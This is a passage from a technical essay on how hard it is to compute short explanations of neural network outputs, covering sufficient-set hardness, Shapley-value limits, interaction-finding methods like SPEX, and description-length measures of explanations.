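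The same numbers show diminishing returns for contrastive sets, where we free features to change the output. Redrawing x2 alone changes the output 12.5% of the time on average, while adding it to the other three raises the rate by only about 3 percentage points. This property, called submodularity, limits how badly a greedy search can do. If no single feature helps much now, no combination can help much more than the sum of its features' separate effects. Always adding the most helpful feature therefore gives a contrastive set that is at most on the order of ln |D| times as long as the shortest one, where |D| is the number of examples in the dataset. The logarithm is about 7 for a thousand examples and 14 for a million. The bound for sufficient sets has an extra term that depends on how much a feature's contribution differs between being added first and last.

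Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a single input, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation within any bounded factor of the shortest one's length unless P = NP, even when the dataset has only one example. For sufficient sets, "bounded" has to mean that the factor doesn't grow with the number of features, because the full list of features is always sufficient. With one example, the free features always take that example's values, so this is the same as the fixed-value case.

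An averaged list may include features whose values count against a particular output, as x1 does on 0111, so it does not replace an explanation of that output. The approximation guarantees also assume that features are independent, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

### How many times we have to run the network

The algorithms considered so far may read the network's weights, but an outsider can often only run the network. In that case, researchers can prove a minimum number of runs without assuming that P differs from NP. Blanc and colleagues consider functions of n features in which every input has a sufficient set of at most k features. For arbitrary functions of this kind, any algorithm needs at least on the order of 2^k + k log n runs. The first term is about a thousand for k = 10 and about 10^15 for k = 50.

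Monotone functions need far fewer runs. Suppose the output always equals one unknown feature out of n. Flipping one feature at a time could take n runs to find it. Flipping half of them shows which half contains it, so repeated halving finds it among a million features in 20 runs. Blanc and colleagues prove that any search that flips only one feature at a time needs on the order of n runs, even when k is 1.

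Their own algorithm needs on the order of k^8 log n runs. It draws random inputs with just enough 1s to make both outputs equally likely, fixes the feature that most influences the output, and repeats until the output can no longer change. Several rounds of this lead to a sufficient set for the given input, and a last pass removes unnecessary features. The bound is lower than one run per feature only for very short explanations. With k = 5 and a million features, it is more than five million runs before the constant factor.

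The algorithm returns at most k features, but k is the length needed for the worst input, and the shortest list for the input in question can be much shorter. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the hardness of the camera problem. The algorithm also has to choose which inputs to run the function on. Someone with only a random sample of past decisions needs at least on the order of 2^k of them, even if the function is monotone.

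### Circuits with guarantees

The camera argument also applies inside a network. Suppose the first layer of the camera network copies the inputs. On the input 1111, we want to keep as few copies as possible and set the rest to 0 without changing the output. The answer is the smallest set of cameras, so finding the smallest circuit of this kind is NP-hard, even though we can test each candidate with a single run.

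Bassan and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the complexity of circuit discovery, by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, as part of the evidence that explanations usually become harder to compute as models become more complex. Adolfi and colleagues also proposed an easier goal, the quasi-minimal circuit, which has at least one part it cannot do without. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example that shows how weak this requirement is. The network in the example outputs the parity of six units. Unit v1 copies x2, v2 and v3 copy x1, v4 and v5 compute the parity of x1 and x2, and v6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x2.

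| Circuit | What we know about it |
|---|---|
| v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 | Removing v1 breaks it |
| v1, v2, v3 | Removing any one unit breaks it |
| v2, v4 | Removing any group of units breaks it |
| v1 | No faithful circuit is smaller |

The second circuit passes a test that removes one unit at a time, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves a circuit that works. A larger circuit can be less faithful than a smaller one, which is not true of sufficient sets of input features.

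A quasi-minimal circuit can also take far fewer tests to find than a circuit in which every edge is necessary. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, we put the parts in a fixed order and use binary search to find a point at which removing one more part breaks the circuit. This takes about 15 tests for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small. Making repeated passes over the edges until every remaining one is necessary could take up to about a billion tests.

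Hadad and colleagues also replace tests on sampled inputs with proofs. They give a verifier the full network and a copy of the circuit, and it tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. One kind of proof covers every input within a small distance of the originals. Another covers every value that the parts outside the circuit could take when the full network runs on inputs from such a region, so the tester has to choose the region but not a single replacement value.

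They tested the method on image models that are standard in verification research but far smaller than current language models. They report that, on these models, tiny changes could make the circuits found by sampling unfaithful, while the proofs ruled this out for their own circuits.

### What the hardness results assume

Proving that a problem is NP-complete requires no unproven assumption, but concluding that it has no fast algorithm requires assuming P ≠ NP. The approximation results of Wäldchen and colleagues and of Bassan and colleagues also assume P ≠ NP.

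The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a stronger assumption. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle about n yes-or-no variables, must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, called this the week's big news. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, and of a similar one from Anthropic, as

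2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

This is far from polynomial, so P can still differ from NP. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the hidden constant, the exponent for a million variables is about 97% of n.

The refutation does weaken estimates of how long the search for explanations must take. Brunner and colleagues derive most of the old estimates, with slightly smaller exponents, from the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. If this hypothesis is true, no algorithm can solve the camera problem for n junctions in time 2^(n^0.99). The camera network has one input per junction, so the same limit applies to finding the smallest sufficient set of a network with n inputs.

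One of Barceló and colleagues' results depends on a different kind of assumption. When k is small, an algorithm may be acceptable even if its running time grows very fast with k, as long as it grows only as a fixed power of everything else. The camera problem has such an algorithm, which takes 2^k steps times the size of the map. Most researchers believe that the clique problem, which asks for k junctions with a street between every two of them, has no such algorithm. ETH implied this, and ETH's refutation removes that argument for the belief without disproving it. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, therefore treats the belief as an assumption in its own right.

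Barceló and colleagues make a related assumption, that the levels of a certain hierarchy of such problems are all different. They use it to prove, for example, that finding the smallest contrastive set is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The refutation doesn't settle this assumption either, but their other results, including those in the table, don't depend on it.

### Worst cases and trained networks

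If their assumptions hold, the theorems show that no efficient algorithm works for every network. The networks in the proofs encode street maps and logic puzzles. Nobody has shown that training produces anything similar, or proved that trained networks are easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case as a limitation, and *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* notes that the theorems do not directly determine how long heuristic methods take.

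Short explanations can also exist when they are hard to find. Every map has a smallest set of camera positions, and that set may be small even if no one can find it. For parity, the shortest list is trivial to find but long, because it always contains every feature.

Some model structures make the search easy. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) study models that add up a separate function of each feature and compare the total with a threshold. If each feature has only a few possible values, we can calculate its lowest and highest contributions and then rank the features much as in a perceptron. This gives the smallest sufficient set in polynomial time, even if each function is a neural network. If the features are continuous, the problem becomes coNP-hard for neural networks, since finding even one function's lowest value can be hard. The problem remains easy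 for continuous features if the functions are cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic polynomials.

Structure also helped in *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026), which audited a digit classifier to find which of 16 image blocks it needs across all inputs, rather than for one output. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every decision. Each block has four possible values, so there are about 4.3 billion possible images, and preserving the decision on all of them takes 15 blocks. Because the classifier is built from a decision tree, Simas could prove this by comparing the tree's endpoints instead of running every image. For each of the four extra blocks, the audit found two images that look the same without that block but get different labels.

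## Scores for single features and for combinations of features

The smallest sufficient set is hard to find, and it doesn't show which of its members mattered most. The most common compact explanation avoids both problems by giving each input feature an attribution score, a single number meant to measure its contribution to the output. The list of scores is only as long as the input, and a reader can shorten it by keeping only the largest.

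### Shapley values

The best-known scores come from a method that Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the reward is the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on a chosen baseline. We start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the output when we switch it. This change depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders:

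φ_i = average of [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

Here B is the set of features switched before i, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values.

For the threshold network on 1111, with 0000 as the baseline, switching x1 changes the output only if one or two of the other inputs were switched before it. If none were, the total only reaches 2, and if all three were, the output is already 1. Since x1 is equally likely to be switched first, second, third or fourth, its score is 1/2. The other inputs share the remaining 1/2 equally, so each scores 1/6. This ranking is sensible, although x1 has three times the score of x2 and only twice the weight.

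In the parity network, the input we switch first changes the output from 0 to 1, the next one changes it back, and so on. Each input raises the output as often as it lowers it, so all four scores are 0, although flipping any one input changes the output. With five inputs, all of them 1, every score would be 1/5.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If v(S) is instead the average output when the features outside S are fair coin flips, the threshold network's scores halve, to 1/4 for x1 and 1/12 for each of the others. The parity scores become −1/8 each, because the average stays at 1/2 until all four inputs are known and then falls to 0. SHAP, a popular method by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, uses a similar average, usually over the training data.

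Calculating the scores directly takes 2^n model outputs, one for each subset of the n features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact calculation is generally feasible only for models with a structure we can exploit, such as decision trees and linear models. For other models, people estimate the scores from a sample of the subsets.

### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

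The parity scores show that a feature with a score of 0 can still matter. People do draw the opposite conclusion in practice. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. They prove that, under certain conditions, no score of this type allows reliable conclusions about what happens when a feature changes:

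1. The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If a network adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The feature is continuous, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
4. The network could be any member of a rich family. Whatever the network does near the input, the family contains networks that do the same there and follow a simple two-piece linear function elsewhere.
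5. The user sees only the scores.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet the first two conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to meet the fourth condition.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature raises or lowers the network's output. By the theorem, no rule based on the scores is better than guessing in the worst case. For example, if a rule is right at least 70% of the time for every network whose output rises, it is right at most 30% of the time for some networks whose output falls.

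An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline be x = 0. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0). Suppose one network outputs x, and a second network's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. The feature gets a score of 1 in both networks, but a small increase in x from 1 raises the first network's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the example to networks with many features, because if a network ignores all features but one, a linear method gives that feature the same score as if it were the only one.

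This is a worst-case result, so the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and two other local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

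The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. The proof covers only continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. A defender of Shapley values could argue that they were never meant to predict nearby outputs. They divide up the difference from the baseline, and a score of 1 does this correctly for both networks in the example. I think that is right, but it means that the scores don't answer the question a refused loan applicant would ask.

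We can answer that question more directly by changing the feature and running the network again. Suppose the output can change at most as fast as the feature, and we want to know whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. Five random trials detect such an effect with a probability of about 92%, according to Bilodeau and colleagues' formula. If ten features can change together, a 90% probability requires about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

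### When features act together

Another limit on scores has nothing to do with the baseline or with how a method calculates them. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, ask how well any list of single-feature scores can predict the effect of deleting several features at once. If a_i is the score of feature i, the error for a deleted set S is

| f(x) − f(x without S) − Σ a_i |

where the sum covers the features in S, and deleting a feature sets it to 0.

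You et al. give the example of a network that outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. When all the inputs are 1, deleting any one of them lowers the output by 1, so each score should be 1. Deleting two inputs also lowers the output by 1, but the scores predict a drop of 2. You et al. add up the errors over all possible deletions and use linear programming to find the smallest total that any scores can achieve. These totals fit an exponential curve for 2 to 20 inputs, and the researchers conjecture that the growth continues.

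We can confirm the conjecture directly for this function. When d is even, giving every input a score of 2/d is optimal, and the total error is one less than the number of ways to choose d/2 of the d inputs. This is 5 for four inputs and 184,755 for twenty. The total grows exponentially, but the number of possible deletions grows even faster, so the average error per deletion falls from 0.31 with four inputs to 0.18 with twenty and 0.08 with a hundred. Most deletions remove about half of the inputs, and scores of 2/d are almost right for those.

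Parity is worse, because its average error doesn't fall. Parity of two or more inputs is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the single inputs, so no list of scores can have an average error below 1/2, which is the error a list of zeros gives.

You et al. also prove a positive result. If a function is a sum of m products of features, m scores are enough to predict the effect of every deletion exactly, provided each score belongs to a group of features and we remove the score when any feature in the group is deleted. The network that outputs 1 only when all d inputs are 1 can then be explained by a single group with a score of 1. We don't yet know how many groups real networks need.

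### Two ways to write an output as a sum

A group's score measures an interaction, which for two features is the effect of switching both minus the effects of switching each alone. John Harsanyi's general formula, from 1963, is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

The output with any set of features switched on is then the baseline output plus I(S) for every group S that is entirely switched on. Each I(S) is the coefficient of an AND term, a product that equals 1 only if all its features are present. The threshold network is

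x1x2 + x1x3 + x1x4 + x2x3x4 − x1x2x3 − x1x2x4 − x1x3x4

and parity is

(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4) − 2·(all six pairs) + 4·(all four triples) − 8·x1x2x3x4

which has 15 terms, one for every non-empty group.

These sums explain the Shapley values, which divide each AND term equally among its members. In the threshold network, x1 gets half of each of three pairs and loses a third of each of three triples, which leaves 1/2. In parity, large interactions cancel, so each input gets 1 − 3 + 4 − 2 = 0.

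A Fourier expansion uses different building blocks. It replaces each input x with 1 − 2x, which is 1 when x is 0 and −1 when x is 1, and multiplies these signs together. Parity then needs only a constant and one term:

1/2 − 1/2 · (1 − 2x1)(1 − 2x2)(1 − 2x3)(1 − 2x4)

Neither expansion is always shorter:

| Output is 1 when | AND terms | Fourier terms, with the constant |
|---|---|---|
| All four inputs are 1 | 1 | 16 |
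| The threshold is reached | 7 | 9 |
| At least one input is 1 | 15 | 16 |
| An odd number of inputs are 1 | 15 | 2 |

With a hundred inputs, parity has about 10^30 AND terms but only two Fourier terms, while the function that requires all ones has one AND term and about 10^30 Fourier terms. Whether an output depends on few interactions is therefore determined by both the network and the chosen expansion. Both expansions are long even for a function as simple as "at least one input is 1".

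### A theorem about sparse interactions

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, argue that well-trained networks usually have few AND terms of any size. They add that these few terms can reproduce the output on every masked version of the input, meaning every version in which baseline values replace some of the features. With all 2^n terms, this is true of any function whatsoever, so the claim has content only if most of the terms are negligible. Their theorem assumes three things:

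1. No interaction involves more than M features, where M is less than the total number n.
2. The average output never falls as more features are left unmasked.
3. The average output does not collapse under masking. With m′ features visible, it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m visible, for some constant p.

Call an interaction salient if its size is at least τ. The number of salient interactions among k features is then at most on the order of

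n^(p+δ) / (τ · |η_k|)

Here δ is a correction term, and η_k is the share of the k-feature effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. If p + δ is small and there is little cancellation, this is far below the number of possible groups of k features.

Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights. They used 1,000 sentences and treated ten words in each as the features, which gives 1,024 possible groups per sentence. The average output rose steadily in 85% to 90% of the sentences, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. They counted an interaction as salient if it was above 5% of the strongest one. The models had about 29 to 51 salient interactions per sentence, compared with the theorem's upper bound of 184 to 293.

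The conditions look plausible for many classifiers, since hiding parts of an input usually makes a classifier less confident. Ren and colleagues name exceptions, including parity, periodic functions and "at least one of these features" rules over many features. But the sentences that broke the second condition also had few salient interactions, about 43 to 80, so sparsity does not require that condition and may have another cause.

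I see three weaknesses in the theorem as evidence that short explanations exist. First, calculating η_k requires knowing the interactions, so we can't use the bound to predict whether a network will be easy to explain. Second, the bound limits the number of salient terms but not the combined effect of the rest. A thousand terms just below the 5% cut-off could total almost 50 times the strongest term, although the measured strengths fell off much faster than that. Third, 30 to 50 interactions make a long explanation for a ten-word input, even though they are a small share of the 1,024 possible interactions.

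*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that only a small fraction of interactions in language models were large. It adds that extracting them exactly still takes a lot of computation, which is why most such experiments use only a few features.

### Finding interactions in long texts

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word scores credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive, though it is the pair that matters. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, describes a method for finding such interactions in inputs of around 1,000 words, which contain far too many groups of words to try one by one.

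SPEX looks for a few large Fourier coefficients. It masks different sets of words, runs the model on each version, and works out from the outputs which coefficients are large:

1. It chooses the masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins, and the outputs reveal only the total of each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
2. It reverses the masking of certain words and runs the model again. A coefficient changes sign if it involves an odd number of those words, so the signs over several such reversals act as a signature of the words involved.
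3. It decodes the signature with an error-correcting code of the kind engineers use for noisy transmissions. The small coefficients in the bin play the part of the noise.
4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other bins they fall into, which may leave a single large one there, and repeats.

Fourier terms are more practical here because the Fourier transform doesn't amplify random noise in the outputs. In the AND expansion, the noise variance for a group of ten words is about 1,000 times that of a single output. We can convert the Fourier terms to AND terms afterwards.

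Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness with the score that Eshbaugh used for surrogates, where 1 is perfect, on random masked versions of each text. For comparison, LIME fits a simple weighted sum with at most one weight per feature:

| Task | Features | Interactions kept | SPEX | LIME | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 22,000–28,000 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 31,000–35,000 |
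| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | about 43,000 |
| Questions on a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 39,000–43,000 |
| Questions on several articles | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 28,000–31,000 |

The tests used a small classifier for the film reviews and a version of Llama with 3 billion weights for the questions. For the longest reviews, 82 interactions explained the output more faithfully than one score per word, even though there were fewer interactions than words. SHAP scored below zero on most of these tests, but it divides up the original output and isn't designed to predict the outputs for masked inputs.

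The faithfulness score here is unusual because it measures how well the explanation predicts the model's response to fragments of the input. A random mask hides each word with probability 1/2, so nearly every test version of a 1,000-word review is missing between 400 and 600 words. These versions are very different from the complete review, whose output we wanted to explain.

Some of the interactions do help explain the original output. For one question about a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found that an interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley" pushed the model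 toward the wrong answer, which suggests that it was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

A small Llama model made the same mistake, but many of the effects that hurt its answer came from words in an innocuous remark about not having stretched. Deleting the remark raised the model's accuracy from 12% to 21%. Changing the input in this way tests the explanation, so it provides better evidence than a plausible story.

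### Using fewer runs

Running a large model tens of thousands of times is too much for one explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by using a pattern in the interactions. When a group of words has a large Fourier coefficient, the groups formed by removing one word usually have large coefficients too. For the strongest interactions in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of these smaller groups had large coefficients.

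Decision trees are good at learning this pattern because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains a collection of small trees to predict the results. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to produce equally faithful explanations, and was three to five times as fast overall. Its explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than single-feature scores.

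The saving depends on the pattern, and the trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random five-way interactions and no smaller ones. Parity is the extreme case because its only interaction involves every input. If a tree tests one input at a time, its predictions don't improve until it has tested them all. SPEX does not need smaller interactions to find larger ones, but Kang and colleagues set its code to handle groups of up to about five features. Neither method would find the two-term explanation of parity on a hundred inputs.

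Measuring interactions isn't always worth the extra runs. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for mathematics. With 300 runs, a method that scores each head separately did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500, even though it searched all 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX searched only 96. ProxySPEX's developers had used 5,000 runs for similar searches, so it would probably have done better here with more runs.

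A successor, ProxySHAP, also trains trees but calculates Shapley values and similar interaction scores directly from them, without cutting the Fourier expansion to a short list. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reports that this gives more accurate scores than ProxySPEX, which by default keeps just enough coefficients to cover 95% of their total squared size. On one dataset, raising the cut-off to 99.9% still discarded more than 48% of the coefficients and barely improved the scores. A list of interactions can therefore predict most masked outputs but still be too short to give the right score for each feature.

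## Measuring an explanation's length in bits

Measuring explanations in bits lets us compare the lengths of different kinds, such as a list of 50 pixels and a list of 82 interactions. Naming one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits, and an explanation's description length is the number of bits needed to write it in a code we fix in advance. Choosing 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a small photograph takes about 284 bits. SPEX kept 82 interactions for the longest film reviews. If each interaction joins two of 1,500 words and has a strength rounded to 8 bits, the list takes about 2,300 bits.

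Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish description length from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. For example, "01" repeated a million times has two million digits, but a one-line program can print it. Suzuki and Wang (2026) use this example in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* to argue that a long explanation with a regular pattern always has a short equivalent. But no algorithm can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string.

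### Why the shortest program explains nothing

Kolmogorov complexity fails as a measure for a single output. If we already have the network f and the input x, the program "run f on x and print the result" produces the output y. So

C(y | f, x) ≤ c

where C is the length of the shortest program that prints y from f and x, and c is the same constant for every network and input. The program is the complete list of arithmetic packed into one instruction. By this measure, the parity of four bits is about as easy to explain as the next word from Kimi K3.

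One repair is to count running time as well. Leonid Levin proposed adding the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Kimi K3's 208 billion operations for one token then add about 38 bits. An explanation that takes a thousand operations to check adds only about 10, so its total is lower than that of rerunning the network if its text is less than about 28 bits longer than the instruction to rerun it. That margin is small because doubling the time adds only one bit. Time could be weighted differently against length, and mathematics doesn't single out a correct weighting.

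A researcher at ARC illustrates the trade-off with AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines everything about the network, but using it means repeating the training. Longer programs could provide the same information faster.

We can also require the explanation to cover many inputs. Rerunning the network then takes one run per input, and a short rule may make most of those runs unnecessary.

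### Surprise accounting

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, proposes a way to weigh an explanation's length against what it covers:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts the choices the explanation has to specify. The second is −log₂ of the probability that the behaviour would occur by chance, given only the explanation.

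Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that looks random but always outputs 1. Its eight binary inputs can be set in 256 ways. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip, or 1 bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

| What the explanation includes | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
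| That, and a pattern in the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Both, and a pattern in the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs 1 for three quarters of random inputs, which lowers the surprise of a 1 from 1 bit to about 0.415 bits. Describing the pattern in the NOT gates takes almost as many bits as it saves. But together with the last pattern, it shows that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two always sends a 1 to the final OR gate.

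Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, negating a copy of it and joining the halves with an OR. This construction fixed 23 binary choices, so there is no reason to expect a shorter explanation.

These numbers depend on what else the circuit could have been. Specifying the last gate takes 1 bit if the only options were AND and OR, but 4 bits if it could have been any of the 16 functions of two inputs. There is no standard set of alternatives, which is an obstacle to defining surprise accounting formally.

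### How much explanation one token can pay for

Suppose our language consists of statements of the form "the output is 1 when an odd (or even) number of these inputs are 1". With four inputs there are 32 such statements, so choosing one takes 5 bits. For the parity network, the right statement explains all 16 outputs, which would take 16 bits to list. If we only want to explain the output on 1111, we use 5 bits to explain 1 bit. The statement is shorter than a list of the outputs it explains only if it explains at least six.

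A language model's next token has the same problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000, naming a token takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so any explanation of a single token that takes more than 17 bits is longer than the token itself. Seventeen bits hold about two characters of ordinary computer text, or about three words of English compressed to one bit per letter, which is close to Claude Shannon's estimate of what is possible. The pixel list is also longer than the label it explains. It takes 284 bits, while the label takes only 3.3 bits when there are ten kinds of object.

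An explanation is worth its length only if it also helps explain other outputs. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe how a model copies a name from earlier in a text, and this description saves 10 bits on every prompt where the mechanism operates. After 100 such prompts, the total savings equal the length of the description. From then on, explaining the output on another such prompt only requires stating that the same mechanism is at work.

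The bits needed to describe a learned dictionary of internal features can likewise be divided among many prompts. If the dictionary has a million entries, naming one takes about 20 bits, which is more than it takes to specify the token itself. But if only 1,000 features are active on the prompt, naming one of those takes about 10 bits.

The limit is also higher when there is more to explain. A 300-token answer can carry about 5,000 bits. Storing the probabilities of all 100,000 possible next tokens at 8 bits each takes 800,000 bits.

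Some outputs may have no explanation shorter than themselves. If a model recites a telephone number it has memorised, the explanation for that output may be an entry in a lookup table. By ARC's standard, a lookup table is good enough when no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

### Limits that apply to every language

Suzuki and Wang prove a limit of this kind for single inputs. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that a model gives output y on input x. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. If such an explanation is ℓ bits long, then

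−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2·log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y from x without access to the network, and c is a constant. The inequality holds because the explanation and a code for y together make a program that prints y. The explanation gives the probabilities, and a standard code can then specify y in about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits.

For one token, C(y | x) is at most about 17 bits plus a constant, so we learn almost nothing from the theorem. It matters more for long outputs. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 random digits and outputs them with near certainty. The digits contain about 3,322 bits, so a completely faithful explanation needs roughly that many, apart from the constant. If the model outputs the first 1,000 digits of π instead, a short program can print them, and the theorem allows a short explanation even if the network's calculation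 is very complicated.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete. The theorem supports this only if a "complete" explanation must give the exact probability of every output. They leave approximate explanations and limits on running time to future work, so an auditor who accepts a small error ε may still get a much shorter explanation.

By Rao's theorem, an exact explanation of a whole network must be at least K(f) bits long, where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for the network's function f. This is true almost by definition, since an exact explanation is itself a program for f. But an explanation can be shorter if it is allowed even one wrong output. For example, if a network computes the parity of 100 bits except on one randomly chosen input, an exact program needs about 100 extra bits to specify that input. The explanation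 "parity" leaves out those bits and is wrong only on that input.

Rao also states that for a random function of n bits, even an explanation almost as long as the full table of 2ⁿ outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is too strong, because storing three quarters of the table and guessing the rest gives an error of about 1/8. The proof multiplies the number of explanations of a given length by the chance that any given one is wrong on less than a quarter of inputs, which works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. The corrected result still rules out short explanations of random functions, but it rests on a counting argument like the one for lists of input features.

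Counting shows that most functions have no short explanation, without identifying them. Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), is a property of one particular function, and it limits how short an explanation can be in any programming language, up to a constant. But we can't calculate it for a trained network. Gregory Chaitin also showed that we can't use a consistent set of axioms to prove that any particular object's complexity is above a certain constant. So we can prove that a network has a short exact description by finding one, but we can't prove that it has no description shorter than a large enough bound.

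### Proofs that use an explanation

If time matters, we can measure an explanation by how much work it saves in a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 151 small networks that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4.

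A proof here consists of a general argument that a certain program never overstates a network's accuracy, and a record of running that program on the network's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so the number of operations is a good measure of the proof's length. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

| How the proof works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
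| Runs every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Checks sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Considers two numbers at a time | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Same, with a cruder way of adding effects | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It relies on attention taking a weighted average, which means that a network that is right on certain simpler sequences made from an input's numbers must also be right on that input. The third proof is another 16 times shorter because it considers fewer combinations and assumes the worst about the rest, but it loses 25 more points.

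This resembles an ablation test that replaces every unexplained part of the network with the most damaging values that part could have, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an arbitrary replacement value. The guarantee is also better when the explanation is more faithful. For example, some of the short proofs replace the attention calculation with its single strongest pattern, and their guarantees were better for networks in which this pattern was more dominant.

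Assuming the worst also makes the short proofs weak. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which raises or lowers a score by 0.1. If their directions are unrelated, the effects mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 1. A proof that doesn't specify their directions has to allow for a change of 10.

Gross and colleagues call such leftovers structureless noise. When they approximated three of the network's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why these errors stay small, in which case the only way to prove that they do is to carry out the full calculation.

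For a single output, one run of the network is a complete proof, so a shorter proof would save little. The method is most useful for comparing explanations that cover many inputs. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used it on the task for which two earlier teams had proposed contradictory mechanisms. The networks in this task learn to compute the result of applying two rearrangements of five objects in sequence. Wu and colleagues' own explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

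Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary whose features describe several layers at once. The error after layer ℓ satisfies

error_ℓ ≤ K_ℓ · error_(ℓ−1) + new error in layer ℓ

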